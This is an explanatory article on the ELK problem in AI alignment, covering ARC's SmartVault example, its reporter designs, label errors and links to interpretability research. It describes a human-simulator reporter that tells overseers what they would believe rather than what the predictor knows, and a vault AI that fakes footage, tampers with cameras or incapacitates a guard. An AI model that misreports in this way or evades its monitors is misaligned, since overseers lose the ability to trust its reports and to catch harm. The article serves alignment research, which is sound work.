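# Human-simulator reporters in eliciting latent knowledge: explanations fitted to one learner

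## What a reporter is, and the two ways it can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Suppose a machine-learning model predicts events well, and in learning to do so has picked up facts that its users cannot observe. The problem is how to get those facts out of the model in ordinary language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They considered training a second model, the reporter, to answer questions about what the first has learned.

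Training might produce either of two reporters. One puts the first model's picture of the world into human terms. The other answers with whatever the person who graded its answers would conclude from the visible evidence. The two reporters agree when that person is right, but when she is wrong, the second repeats her mistake even though the first model contains the correct answer.

### The vault and its predictor

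ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (devices that a computer can move or switch), which can stop very sophisticated robbers when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so she has an AI system do it.

The core of that system is the predictor. It takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge predicted videos good or bad, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well. A person can follow some of these sequences step by step. Many are far too complicated for that, but she can still judge the predicted video.

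But she is judging a video. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just like footage of a safe diamond. A search for plans with good-looking videos would not rule these out. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the report, the thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this, partly because extra sensors may stop working against more sophisticated plans, and partly because the owner would be buying sensors to protect her diamond from her own security system. Sending a guard in to check has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

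ARC would rather use what the predictor has already worked out. If a plan involves hacking the camera, the predictor has to take the hack into account to predict the later footage accurately, so the tampering must show up somewhere in its internal workings. If the owner could get a reliable answer to "does the video show what is really in the room?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the hack works.

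### What the reporter reads

A model here is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The predictor's loss depends on how well its predictions match the real footage. The procedure doesn't specify how the function should compute its results internally, and people so far understand only part of what happens inside large models.

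ARC pictures the predictor first working out what is going on and then extracting a video from that. The first stage produces the latent state z, the predictor's internal description of the situation. In the report's pseudocode, the predictor computes a probability distribution from the opening footage and the actions, then samples z, a list of numbers, from it. A separate function turns z into the predicted observations o(z), the footage that should follow. Much of what z contains may not affect o(z), such as where the robber is after he leaves the room.

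The reporter is attached to the first stage as a second "head", an extra output that shares the internal computation but has its own training target. It takes a question q and the latent state z, and returns an answer. Astral Codex Ten explains that this design is attractive because the new head has access to everything the system has computed, and its training rewards truthful answers regardless of what the rest of the system was trained to do.

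In the simplest version of the training, a person called the labeler supplies that reward. She watches some footage, asks a question that she thinks has an unambiguous answer, and grades the reporter's answer, with a loss of zero for a good one. She can follow what happens in the training cases, for instance because a weak AI is operating the vault and any tampering it attempts is extremely obvious. The hope is that a reporter that does well on these cases will also answer correctly when the plans become too clever for her. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

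### Two ways to compute an answer

To see how the hope might fail, ARC assumes that the predictor and the labeler both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it. For example, one node might represent whether the diamond is in the room and another whether someone has hacked the camera, with arrows from both to a third node for what the camera shows. The net gives the probability of each value of a node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the values of all the others.

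The predictor fixes the opening footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The labeler has a different net, with nodes for the things she thinks about. She sees the opening footage, the actions and the later footage, infers the values of her other nodes, and answers a question using the nodes it concerns.

A reporter could go about its job like this:

1. Take the latent state z, with everything the predictor has inferred.
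2. For each of the labeler's concepts that bears on q, apply a function that computes its value from the predictor's nodes.
3. Answer q from those values, as the labeler would if she had them.

ARC calls this reporter the direct translator. Write its answer as t(q, z).

It could also go about it like this:

1. Take z and keep only the predicted observations, o(z).
2. Run the labeler's own inference on them, to find the values she would give to her concepts after watching that video.
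3. Answer q from those values.

This is the human simulator, and its answer is h(q, o(z)), where h is the labeler's inference from observations. The notation omits the opening footage and the actions because the labeler and both reporters have them. The letters t and h are shorthand and not ARC's. In ARC's summary, the direct translator fills in the labeler's concepts with what she should believe, and the human simulator fills them in with what she would believe.

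Let z₁ be a situation in which the diamond is safe and z₂ one in which it is gone but a hacked camera shows it in place, with o(z₁) = o(z₂). Then h(q, o(z₁)) = h(q, o(z₂)) for every question q, however clever the labeler is, because h receives the same input. The direct translator reads z itself, so t(q, z₁) and t(q, z₂) can differ. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* works through such a pair with the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

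| What happens | What the video shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond goes, and the hacked camera hides it | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

Another example in the 2021 report makes both computations exact. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Suppose the predictor has learned these rules and its latent state is a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1000-by-1000 block, and they think in terms of objects, including one kind that has size 5 and moves diagonally.

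A reporter might be asked how probable it is that such an object is at a certain place at a certain time. Both kinds of reporter start from the same z, but only the human simulator contains a model of a person. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern is there at that time. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, works out what a person would infer about objects from the counts alone, and reports that person's probability, averaged over the histories.

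On cases where the labeler is right, t and h give the same answers, so her labels provide no ground for choosing between them.

### When the two descriptions do not line up

The direct translator needs functions that map the predictor's variables to the labeler's. ARC's simplest example is the location of the diamond. The labeler might have a single node for this, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one node for every position in space, recording what is there. Translation is then tedious but easy, because the translator only has to search the positions for the diamond and check which of the labeler's values its coordinates fall under.

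This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and the human describe the world with different variables. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in a post, *ARC's first technical report*, which locates the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on this question long before ARC did, under the name ontology identification, and ARC credits them.

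Most mismatches would be harder to translate than the one with coordinates. An AI might model the world as atoms where people see solid objects. Or it might work at a higher level than people do, making long-range forecasts from principles of sociology without reference to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which the predictor's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and may not resemble any human concept. They give the example of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2021, researchers could recognise only part of what happened inside these models.

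The definition of t also has a gap. ARC admits in a footnote that it has no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why they should exist. The intuition is that the predictor's net and the labeler's net both correspond to reality, since both make good predictions, so one could translate from the first to reality and from reality to the second. But this intuition doesn't provide a way to compute the functions, so ARC has no general definition of the reporter it wants. The human simulator, the reporter ARC fears, is defined by a single person's conclusions, so anyone who wants to know h(q, o(z)) for a particular video can show the labeler the video and ask her. ARC works around the gap in t's definition by using cases like the Game of Life, in which the right translation is clear.

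### What counts as failure

ARC counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the question is a straightforward one about the world that the model understands, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows the right answer. The clearest case of such knowledge is when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but its answer denies that the event happened. For example, all these conditions are met when a predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because a convincing fake will be standing there, and the reporter answers "yes, the diamond is still in the room".

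ARC calls this narrow elicitation, and uses borderline cases to show its limits. If an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, it should answer yes. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. But if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, ARC does not require a correct answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. The reporter also does not have to explain events beyond human understanding, and may attribute them to chance.

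Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety. People can put off the harder questions about what they want if AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to grow wiser. Also, if it has become unclear whether somebody is alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

The word "knows" carries much of the weight here, and ARC has no formal definition of it. It does not expect to find one before someone solves the problem. What it offers is a set of informal criteria. Suppose the model gives answer A to a question about some fact Z, and A′ is the better answer. A case that clearly meets all of the following is strong evidence that the model knew A′ was better:

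- The question is plainly about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model has a full grasp of how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly wherever the human could work out Z herself.
- Z matters to the task the model was trained on, so that different outputs would have scored well if Z had been different.
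- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it.
- On this very input, that feature gives the model a lower loss than it would have had if A had been the better answer.

ARC does not claim that knowledge requires all of these criteria, and some questions about the vault fit them better than others. Once a hacked camera plays a fixed recording, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is. The predictor needs information about the tampering to forecast the footage, so the last few criteria most clearly justify saying that it "knows" about the tampering.

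Until someone finds a better test, ARC relies on human judgment to decide whether the predictor knew the answer. ARC argues that the failures it has found so far are clear, because the human simulator gets even simple questions wrong, however well the predictor understands the situation. ARC would count it as considerable progress if the only remaining dispute were whether the predictor really knew.

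### Builder and breaker

ARC studies the problem through a game played on paper between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, an imagined world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

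The vault example was one round. The builder proposed training on questions that the labeler can answer with confidence. The breaker supposed that the predictor and labeler use different Bayes nets, the builder asked for the direct translator, and the breaker responded with the human simulator. In later rounds, the builder tries other kinds of data and then regularizers, which are penalties added to the loss to favour one reporter over another that fits the data equally well.

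A counterexample in this game must be coherent but need not be likely. Christiano and colleagues concede that real neural networks do not carry out tidy inference in a Bayes net. But they argue that a strategy meant to work for any predictor must also work for one that does, and that it would be odd for a reporter to succeed with messy predictors and fail with a tidy one. They also do not expect the messiness to make honest reporters easier to train.

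ARC holds strategies to the worst case because it fears that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. It is also practical, since researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. In his post *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that at least appears to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story of how it goes badly wrong. The 2021 report gives his estimate for ELK in the worst case as perhaps 50%, with a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

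The standard is limited because a counterexample shows only that a strategy could fail, not how often it would fail with the models people actually build. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that ELK is unsolved in the worst case, and that the situations in the counterexamples may or may not come up in practice.

That post invited the public to play the builder. In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies that could handle every counterexample it had described. A winning entry had to force the breaker to find a new counterexample, but did not have to solve the problem. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges first reviewed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them. By the end ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and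 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

No prize exceeded $20,000. ARC had reserved the full $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already thought about, and it had underestimated how much the entries would overlap. Its summary of the results covers about 90% of the submissions and groups the main types of proposal by the counterexamples that defeat them.

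## Why human labels cannot separate the two reporters

In the simplest form of training, only the reporter's answers count. Suppose the labeler has answered n questions, and write aᵢ for her answer to question qᵢ about the situation with latent state zᵢ. A reporter r incurs a penalty ℓ of 0 when its answer matches hers and 1 when it doesn't. Its loss is the average penalty:

L(r) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(r(qᵢ, zᵢ), aᵢ)

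If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to all n questions, every term in this sum is the same for both, so they have the same loss. The data therefore don't make gradient descent more likely to produce one than the other.

Ten million labels of this kind would be no better than ten thousand. To separate the two reporters, the labeler would need a question on which t and h differ, but she can't supply a useful label for such a question. The human simulator computes her honest answer, so her label never counts against it unless she makes a mistake in recording that answer. This is true whether she is wrong and the predictor is right, or she is right and the predictor is wrong.

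The inductive bias of the learning procedure, meaning its tendency to find some functions sooner than others that fit the data equally well, then determines which reporter training produces. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they consider that reason enough to distrust the method. Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin flip.

Christiano had raised the problem earlier the same year. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he considers an AI system that makes money for its owner and also answers her questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell her about the merger. The "naive" strategy is to train it on questions that people can reliably answer. Christiano calls honest answering the intended policy, and he calls the alternative the instrumental policy because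 it gives good answers only as a means to a low loss. After seven years of talking to machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected smart enough models to learn the intended policy. The equal-loss argument does not refute them, but it does mean that their expectation depends on inductive bias, and that a perfect score on the training questions is no evidence that a model has learned the intended policy.

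### When some of the labels are wrong

Now suppose that 5 of the labeler's 10,000 labels are confidently wrong. In those five videos, a good fake had replaced the diamond and the predictor's latent state recorded the swap, but she wrote that the diamond was safe. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, for an average loss of 0. The direct translator gives the true answer in the five cases, so it matches 9,995 labels and has an average loss of 0.0005. The two reporters tied when every label was correct, but now the human simulator, which is the one we don't want, has the lower loss.

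A gap of 0.0005 adds up over a large dataset. Suppose each reporter puts a probability of 99% on its own answer and 1% on the opposite one. Each wrong label is then 99 times as probable under the human simulator as under the direct translator, which is log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits of evidence, where one bit is a factor of two. Suppose also that, before any data come in, the learning procedure favours the direct translator by 1,000 bits, or a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. About 151 wrong labels cancel this advantage, and a gap of 0.0005, or five wrong labels per 10,000, produces that many in roughly 300,000 labels. These figures are invented, but Christiano also concludes in *A problem and three ideas* (2021) that even a small advantage from errors will win out if the dataset is large enough.

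A labeling error favors the human simulator only if it follows from how the labeler reasons about what she sees, and if the model knows the right answer. Neither reporter can predict random errors, so both lose equally when they occur. Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model doesn't know the chair is there, the bad label does no harm, because an honest answer would have been wrong too. If the model does know, the label pushes training away from honest answers and towards copying the person's answer. Christiano therefore aims for labels that are not wrong in any way the model could identify, which is easier than avoiding all errors.

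ARC suggests several ways of getting closer to this. One is to compare each answer with an alternative and penalize it only if it is unambiguously worse. People can word a correct answer in many ways, and a loss that requires the labeler's exact words rewards a reporter for modelling her. Another is to train an AI critic to raise caveats about the labeler's judgments. She may then decline to judge many cases, which is fine as long as she is confident about enough of the rest. Finally, if a handful of labels make the difference between the two reporters, those labels should have an unusually large influence on what the reporter says in confusing situations. Researchers could try to find them by computing that influence, and then recheck or discard them.

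The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues think training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The labeler with five mistakes is above that limit. For a dataset of a billion labels, they consider an error rate of one in a billion and think it is achievable with enough care and paranoia. The critics also pose a risk, since a sufficiently sophisticated AI might persuade the labeler to doubt anything.

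At best, all of these remedies together would make the two reporters fit the labels equally well again. ARC accepts this and treats labelling errors as the lesser problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had considered them more important because he expected that, for a powerful enough AI, the best model of the labels would always include a model of the person who made them. Christiano and colleagues reply that training could produce the wrong reporter even with perfect labels, so a method that favours the direct translator has to come first. Such a method would also tolerate a small number of errors, though nobody can say how many until the method exists.

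### Three better-informed labelers

Whether the two reporters tie depends on who does the labeling. A simulation of the observer would score worse if the labels came from someone who knew what had really happened in cases that fool the observer. ARC tries three such labelers in turn, each time assuming that the technique behind the labeler works as well as anyone could hope.

A trusted operator works the vault's actuators by hand, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer, who is just as clever, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore contradicts the operator's label, while the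 direct translator matches it.

But the operator and the observer understand the world in the same way, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. Another bad reporter can therefore match the operator's labels by doing the best inference it can in the human Bayes net from the predicted video, checking all hundred vulnerabilities instead of three. Christiano and colleagues argue that in training this reporter errs only when the predictor has missed the trick, and then the direct translator errs too. The losses are equal again. The two reporters give different answers later, when the system finds an attack that exploits something missing from the human net. ARC imagines one that corrupts the computer's memory through a fact about transistors that people don't know, so the reporter can't find it by checking more of the vulnerabilities people know about.

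A labeler who knew about the transistors would catch the attack, so ARC supposes that AI systems help people learn more. ARC uses "doing science" for every way people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. The AI systems that help might themselves be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent this, roughly by training AI only on tasks that people can divide repeatedly until each part is small enough for a person to check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these proposals work. An operator with this help can carry out the transistor attack and label it correctly, and the reporter confined to the original human net fails.

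The reporter that survives does its best inference in the improved net. It will still miss an attack if the predictor knows something that even the assisted humans do not, and Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Gradient descent changes the predictor's net in whatever way fits the data, whereas people doing science make only changes they understand, so the two processes need not acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. ARC's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far less compute than training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor, so it can't wait for people to learn everything the predictor knows. This counterexample is the least secure of the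 three because it rests on a claim about relative compute requirements that ARC calls plausible but does not try to establish. Showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn would undermine it.

If gradient descent is so much more efficient, perhaps the labeler could use it to improve her own understanding. That is the idea of imitative generalization, which works roughly as follows:

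1. Consider the changes that a person could make to her Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict, for any proposed change, what forecasts she would make (with AI assistance) after adopting it.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that she considers improbable.

She adopts the result, uses it to operate the vault, and labels what happens. Her net is now the best that could be found within the predictor's training budget, so a reporter limited to what science could have discovered on that budget will get some of her labels wrong.

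The net that predicts best may not contain nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". Or it may keep them but change what they mean, which is worse if she doesn't notice. The hope is that the search leaves these nodes as they were and adds to her net, for instance by improving her account of transistors. If it removes or changes them, she could predict the footage very well and still have no way to tell whether the diamond is in the room. She could then label only the observations, and the sequence of better labelers would stop there.

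Christiano and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. They compare the labeler to people in a simulated universe who are given the simulation's code, and a computer to run it on, by the aliens simulating them. Working out the rules unaided might have taken these people tens of thousands of years. With the program, they might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. ARC wants to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive, but it has no such description. Without one, the labeler has a net that makes excellent predictions but still doesn't know how to use it to find out about the diamond.

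### The reporter changes with the labeler

Suppose the labeler uses a model of the world, M. As long as M contains the concepts in the question, there is a reporter that does inference in M from the predicted footage and reproduces her labels. If she gets a better M, the old reporter no longer matches her labels, but a new reporter that does inference in the better M does. Christiano and colleagues still call this reporter the human simulator, even when M is a net that no unaided human ever had.

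With better labels, each new reporter answers correctly in more situations than the one before, which might be enough if the predictor knew little that the improved labeler did not. But the labels cover only the cases that M can handle, so they can't show how much more the predictor knows. Christiano had met the same obstacle in *A problem and three ideas*. If a blackmailer might control the people who answer the questions, adding carefully labeled cases of blackmail to the training set may not solve the problem, because the model may learn whatever process actually produced the labels, and nobody can produce correct labels where that process goes wrong.

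None of this requires the reporter to have the labeler's approval as a goal. On one diagnosis, the essential fault is that the reporter works out answers on its own instead of reading the predictor. Reasoning like a human is one way to do that, but a reporter could also reason with concepts that no human has, get every training question right, and be almost as limited. A system trained only on questions and correct answers, without a predictor, would learn to answer the sort of question that people can answer. It would fail on much harder ones whatever its goal was, because its training didn't give it the ability to answer them. ELK includes a predictor because training on sensor data can go beyond what people can label.

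This explains why better labels keep producing new bad reporters, but it leaves out two things. First, errors in the labels specifically favour imitation. A reporter that reasoned independently and correctly would not repeat the labeler's five mistakes, so it would lose to the human simulator by the same 0.0005 as the direct translator. Second, a reporter can read the predictor and still be a human simulator, if the part it reads is the predictor's forecast of what people will say.

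### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

A predictor that forecasts footage with people in it has to model people. A reporter could reuse that model to work out the labeler's answer, and Christiano mainly had this case in mind before the ARC report. *A problem and three ideas* illustrates it with invented figures for the number of bits needed to describe each model. The model of the world takes a trillion bits. Answering honestly takes 10,000 more, to specify how human language relates to that model. Copying people instead takes only 1,000 more, because the people in the model already know how to use language. A learning procedure that favors short descriptions will therefore choose the copier.

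Christiano proposed using the rules of translation to save bits elsewhere. The model has two heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts human answers, and training fills it in by stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest on the condition that the heads agree on the training questions, which rules out nearly all the humans the model could have described. If only one possible human in 2^10,000 uses language as the honest head prescribes, the condition saves 10,000 bits, so the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the copier.

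So the two reporters tie again. To break the tie, Christiano added a second, more careful labeling process that catches some of the first one's mistakes. He described the assumptions he needed as "somewhat-heroic". Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the idea with him, identified numerous problems with the proposal, and ways to patch some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

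Christiano then found a case that the proposal didn't seem to cover. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), he writes the two ways of answering a question q, given observations ω, as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here, s is a possible history of the world as the human describes it, P is her probability distribution over such histories, and O(s) is what she would observe if s were true. The primed symbols are the AI's counterparts, and c translates its histories into hers. A model needs only P and O to copy the human, but it needs c, which may be complicated, to answer as intended. Copying could therefore be simpler even if the AI had no other reason to model people.

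He was not sure of this. He thought c might be simple after all, and said the whole argument felt shaky. He also considered making HumanAnswer harder to compute by having AI helpers gather observations in increasingly ingenious ways, but he suspected simple strategies could ignore most of the detail. He also found it odd that people should have to build physical sensors to get information their model already had.

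The ARC report nevertheless builds on the case where the reporter learns to model the human by itself, and leaves the borrowed model of people to an appendix. Christiano and colleagues think borrowing is likely in practice, and almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They set it aside because preventing it would not be enough. A reporter that can't reuse the predictor's knowledge of people can still learn to simulate the labeler on its own, and that may still be simpler than translating. A method that prevents this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably deal with the borrowed model too. The case without borrowing also needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise in any domain, including one where the predictor has nothing to learn about people.

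## Explanations judged by one learner and explanations valid for any learner

A reporter's perfect score on the labeler's answers depends partly on the labeler, because a better-informed labeler would favor a different reporter. The same difficulty arises in interpretability, the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability researchers score an explanation by what it does for its recipient, so the score can change with the recipient.

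A learner is anyone or anything that draws conclusions from an explanation. An explanation is learner-specific if its success is defined by its effect on one particular learner or by its agreement with that learner's conclusions. A criterion is learner-agnostic if it gives the same result when a different learner is substituted. Neither term comes from ARC. The human simulator's answers are learner-specific because agreement with the labeler is the only standard that h(q, o(z)) always meets.

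### Scoring an explanation by its effect on a learner

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it improves people's predictions. They tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear evidence of improvement in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

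Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, made this a test of teaching. A model called the teacher labels some examples, and a student learns from them to predict the teacher's outputs. Another copy of the student learns from the same examples with explanations attached. Neither copy sees explanations in the final exam. If f_T is the teacher and f_S a student, the student's simulation accuracy is

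A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The student's accuracy is the share of new inputs x on which it agrees with the teacher. The value of the explanations is the accuracy of a student that had them minus the accuracy of one that didn't. Pruthi and colleagues compare the teacher to an admissions committee that attaches reasons to its past decisions. Good reasons help later applicants predict the committee's decisions, unlike a form letter about the number of applications.

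Withholding explanations at the exam prevents a student from reading the answer off an explanation that merely encodes it. For example, an "explanation" of a verdict on a movie review could highlight the opening words if the verdict is positive and the words after them if it is negative. When the researchers supplied such highlights only in training, one student's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82.8%. With 600 examples and passages that people had highlighted for good reasons, a student's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%.

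The students in most of these experiments were language models. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the student, how it learns and how many examples it gets, and they address this by using a varied set of students. Rankings of explanation methods agreed moderately across students and ways of learning, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one comparison with 8,000 examples, highlights from DeepLIFT, a method that scores each word by its contribution to the teacher's output, raised a larger student's accuracy from 94.5% to 95.3% and lowered a smaller student's from 94.9% to 94.1%. Differences this small may be partly chance, but whether DeepLIFT appeared to help depended on which student was tested.

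Results from human students did not support the ranking found with machine students. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without highlights. They averaged 69% with the method that had helped the machines most, 68% with LIME, a popular alternative, and 75% with random highlights. With about ten people per method, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that random highlights are better for people.

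Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, put human and machine learners side by side on the same cases. Their explanations are sentences, and the learner sees them while predicting. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Many explanations simply give the output away, so the researchers average the scores separately for leaking explanations, from which the learner could predict the output without seeing the input, and for all others. The final score is the mean of the two averages:

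LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Three of the researchers then replaced the language model as the learner for 600 examples. Of the 159 explanations that had helped the language model, 50 also helped the human and 104 made no difference, typically because a person could predict the output from the input alone. Of the 85 that had misled the language model, 56 had no effect on the human. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.29. People were also better at predicting people's answers, and language models at predicting model outputs. So a language model is only a rough substitute for a human learner. ARC considered a related step for ELK, rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI.

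### One message and two learners

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the dependence on the learner. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much a message reduces uncertainty for someone with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message can carry as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text, even though someone who can't decrypt it can't use that information.

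Xu and colleagues therefore describe a learner by the set V of prediction rules that she is able to use. A rule f takes a message x, or no message (written ∅), and returns a probability for each value of the unknown Y. Her uncertainty about Y is her average surprise when she uses the best rule in V:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[x\](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[∅\](y)]

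The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which the message lowers that uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The set V must also allow her to ignore the message, so this quantity is never negative.

Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of all nights, and the only evidence about it is a pair of lights. The lights match when the diamond is there and differ when it is gone. Either way, each light is on half the time. Ann can compare the lights, while Ben can use only the left one. Before looking, both give a 50% chance that the diamond is there, so their surprise at the answer is 1 bit. After looking, Ann is certain and her surprise is 0, so the lights contain 1 bit of usable information for her. Ben still gives a 50% chance, so the lights contain no usable information for him.

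Now a third person compares the lights and hands Ben a card that reads "match" or "differ". The card contains 1 usable bit for him, although it adds nothing to what the lights already showed. In Shannon's theory, processing a message can never increase its information, but it can increase the usable information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decryption. An explanation of a model similarly takes information that was already in the model and puts it in a form the learner can use.

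*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, describes it as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". If V contains every possible rule, the measure no longer depends on the observer and the formula becomes Shannon's again. But then the best explanation of the predictor would be a printout of its latent state, because no reporter's answer could contain more information about the vault than z does, and the vault's owner couldn't read the printout. Pruthi and colleagues face the same problem, because a teacher could "explain" itself perfectly to a machine student by handing over all its parameters. They exclude this partly by allowing only explanations in a form that people can read, such as highlighted words. A measure that leaves out the learner applies to any learner, but it can't distinguish explaining information from merely containing it.

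The formula can depend on the labeler through Y as well as through V. If Y is the labeler's own answer, the human simulator's output contains all the information about Y. Suppose instead that Y is whether the diamond is in the vault, and that the footage always shows the diamond but it is there in only half the cases. The human simulator always says "yes", which gives every learner 0 bits about Y, while the direct translator's answer gives 1 bit to any learner that can distinguish "yes" from "no".

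More generally, the human simulator computes its answer entirely from evidence the labeler already has, so by Shannon's measure the answer adds no information about any fact to that evidence. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that usable information can also measure what a message adds to something the learner already has. By this measure, the answer might still help a less capable learner, because it saves the work of inference, but it only repeats the labeler's own conclusion.

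So information theory does provide an objection to the human simulator that applies to every learner. But measuring the bits requires knowing whether the diamond was there in the cases where the footage misleads, and the labels can't cover those cases. An answer that contains something the footage doesn't also fails to prove that the reporter is translating, since a reporter could attach irrelevant details from z to the labeler's conclusions.

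*Mecha-nudges for Machines* gives a version of the measure for individual cases, which is negative when the learner would have predicted better without the message. Suppose the labeler would put the chance that the diamond is still there at 50% without the reporter, and at 99% once it says "yes". If the diamond is gone, the answer raises her surprise at that outcome from 1 bit to about 6.6 bits, so its value to her is about −5.6 bits.

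### Convincing the labeler and matching the predictor

Researchers who work on explaining language-processing models would describe this problem as plausibility without faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is then used to explain another model's decisions. The generator's explanations will probably sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

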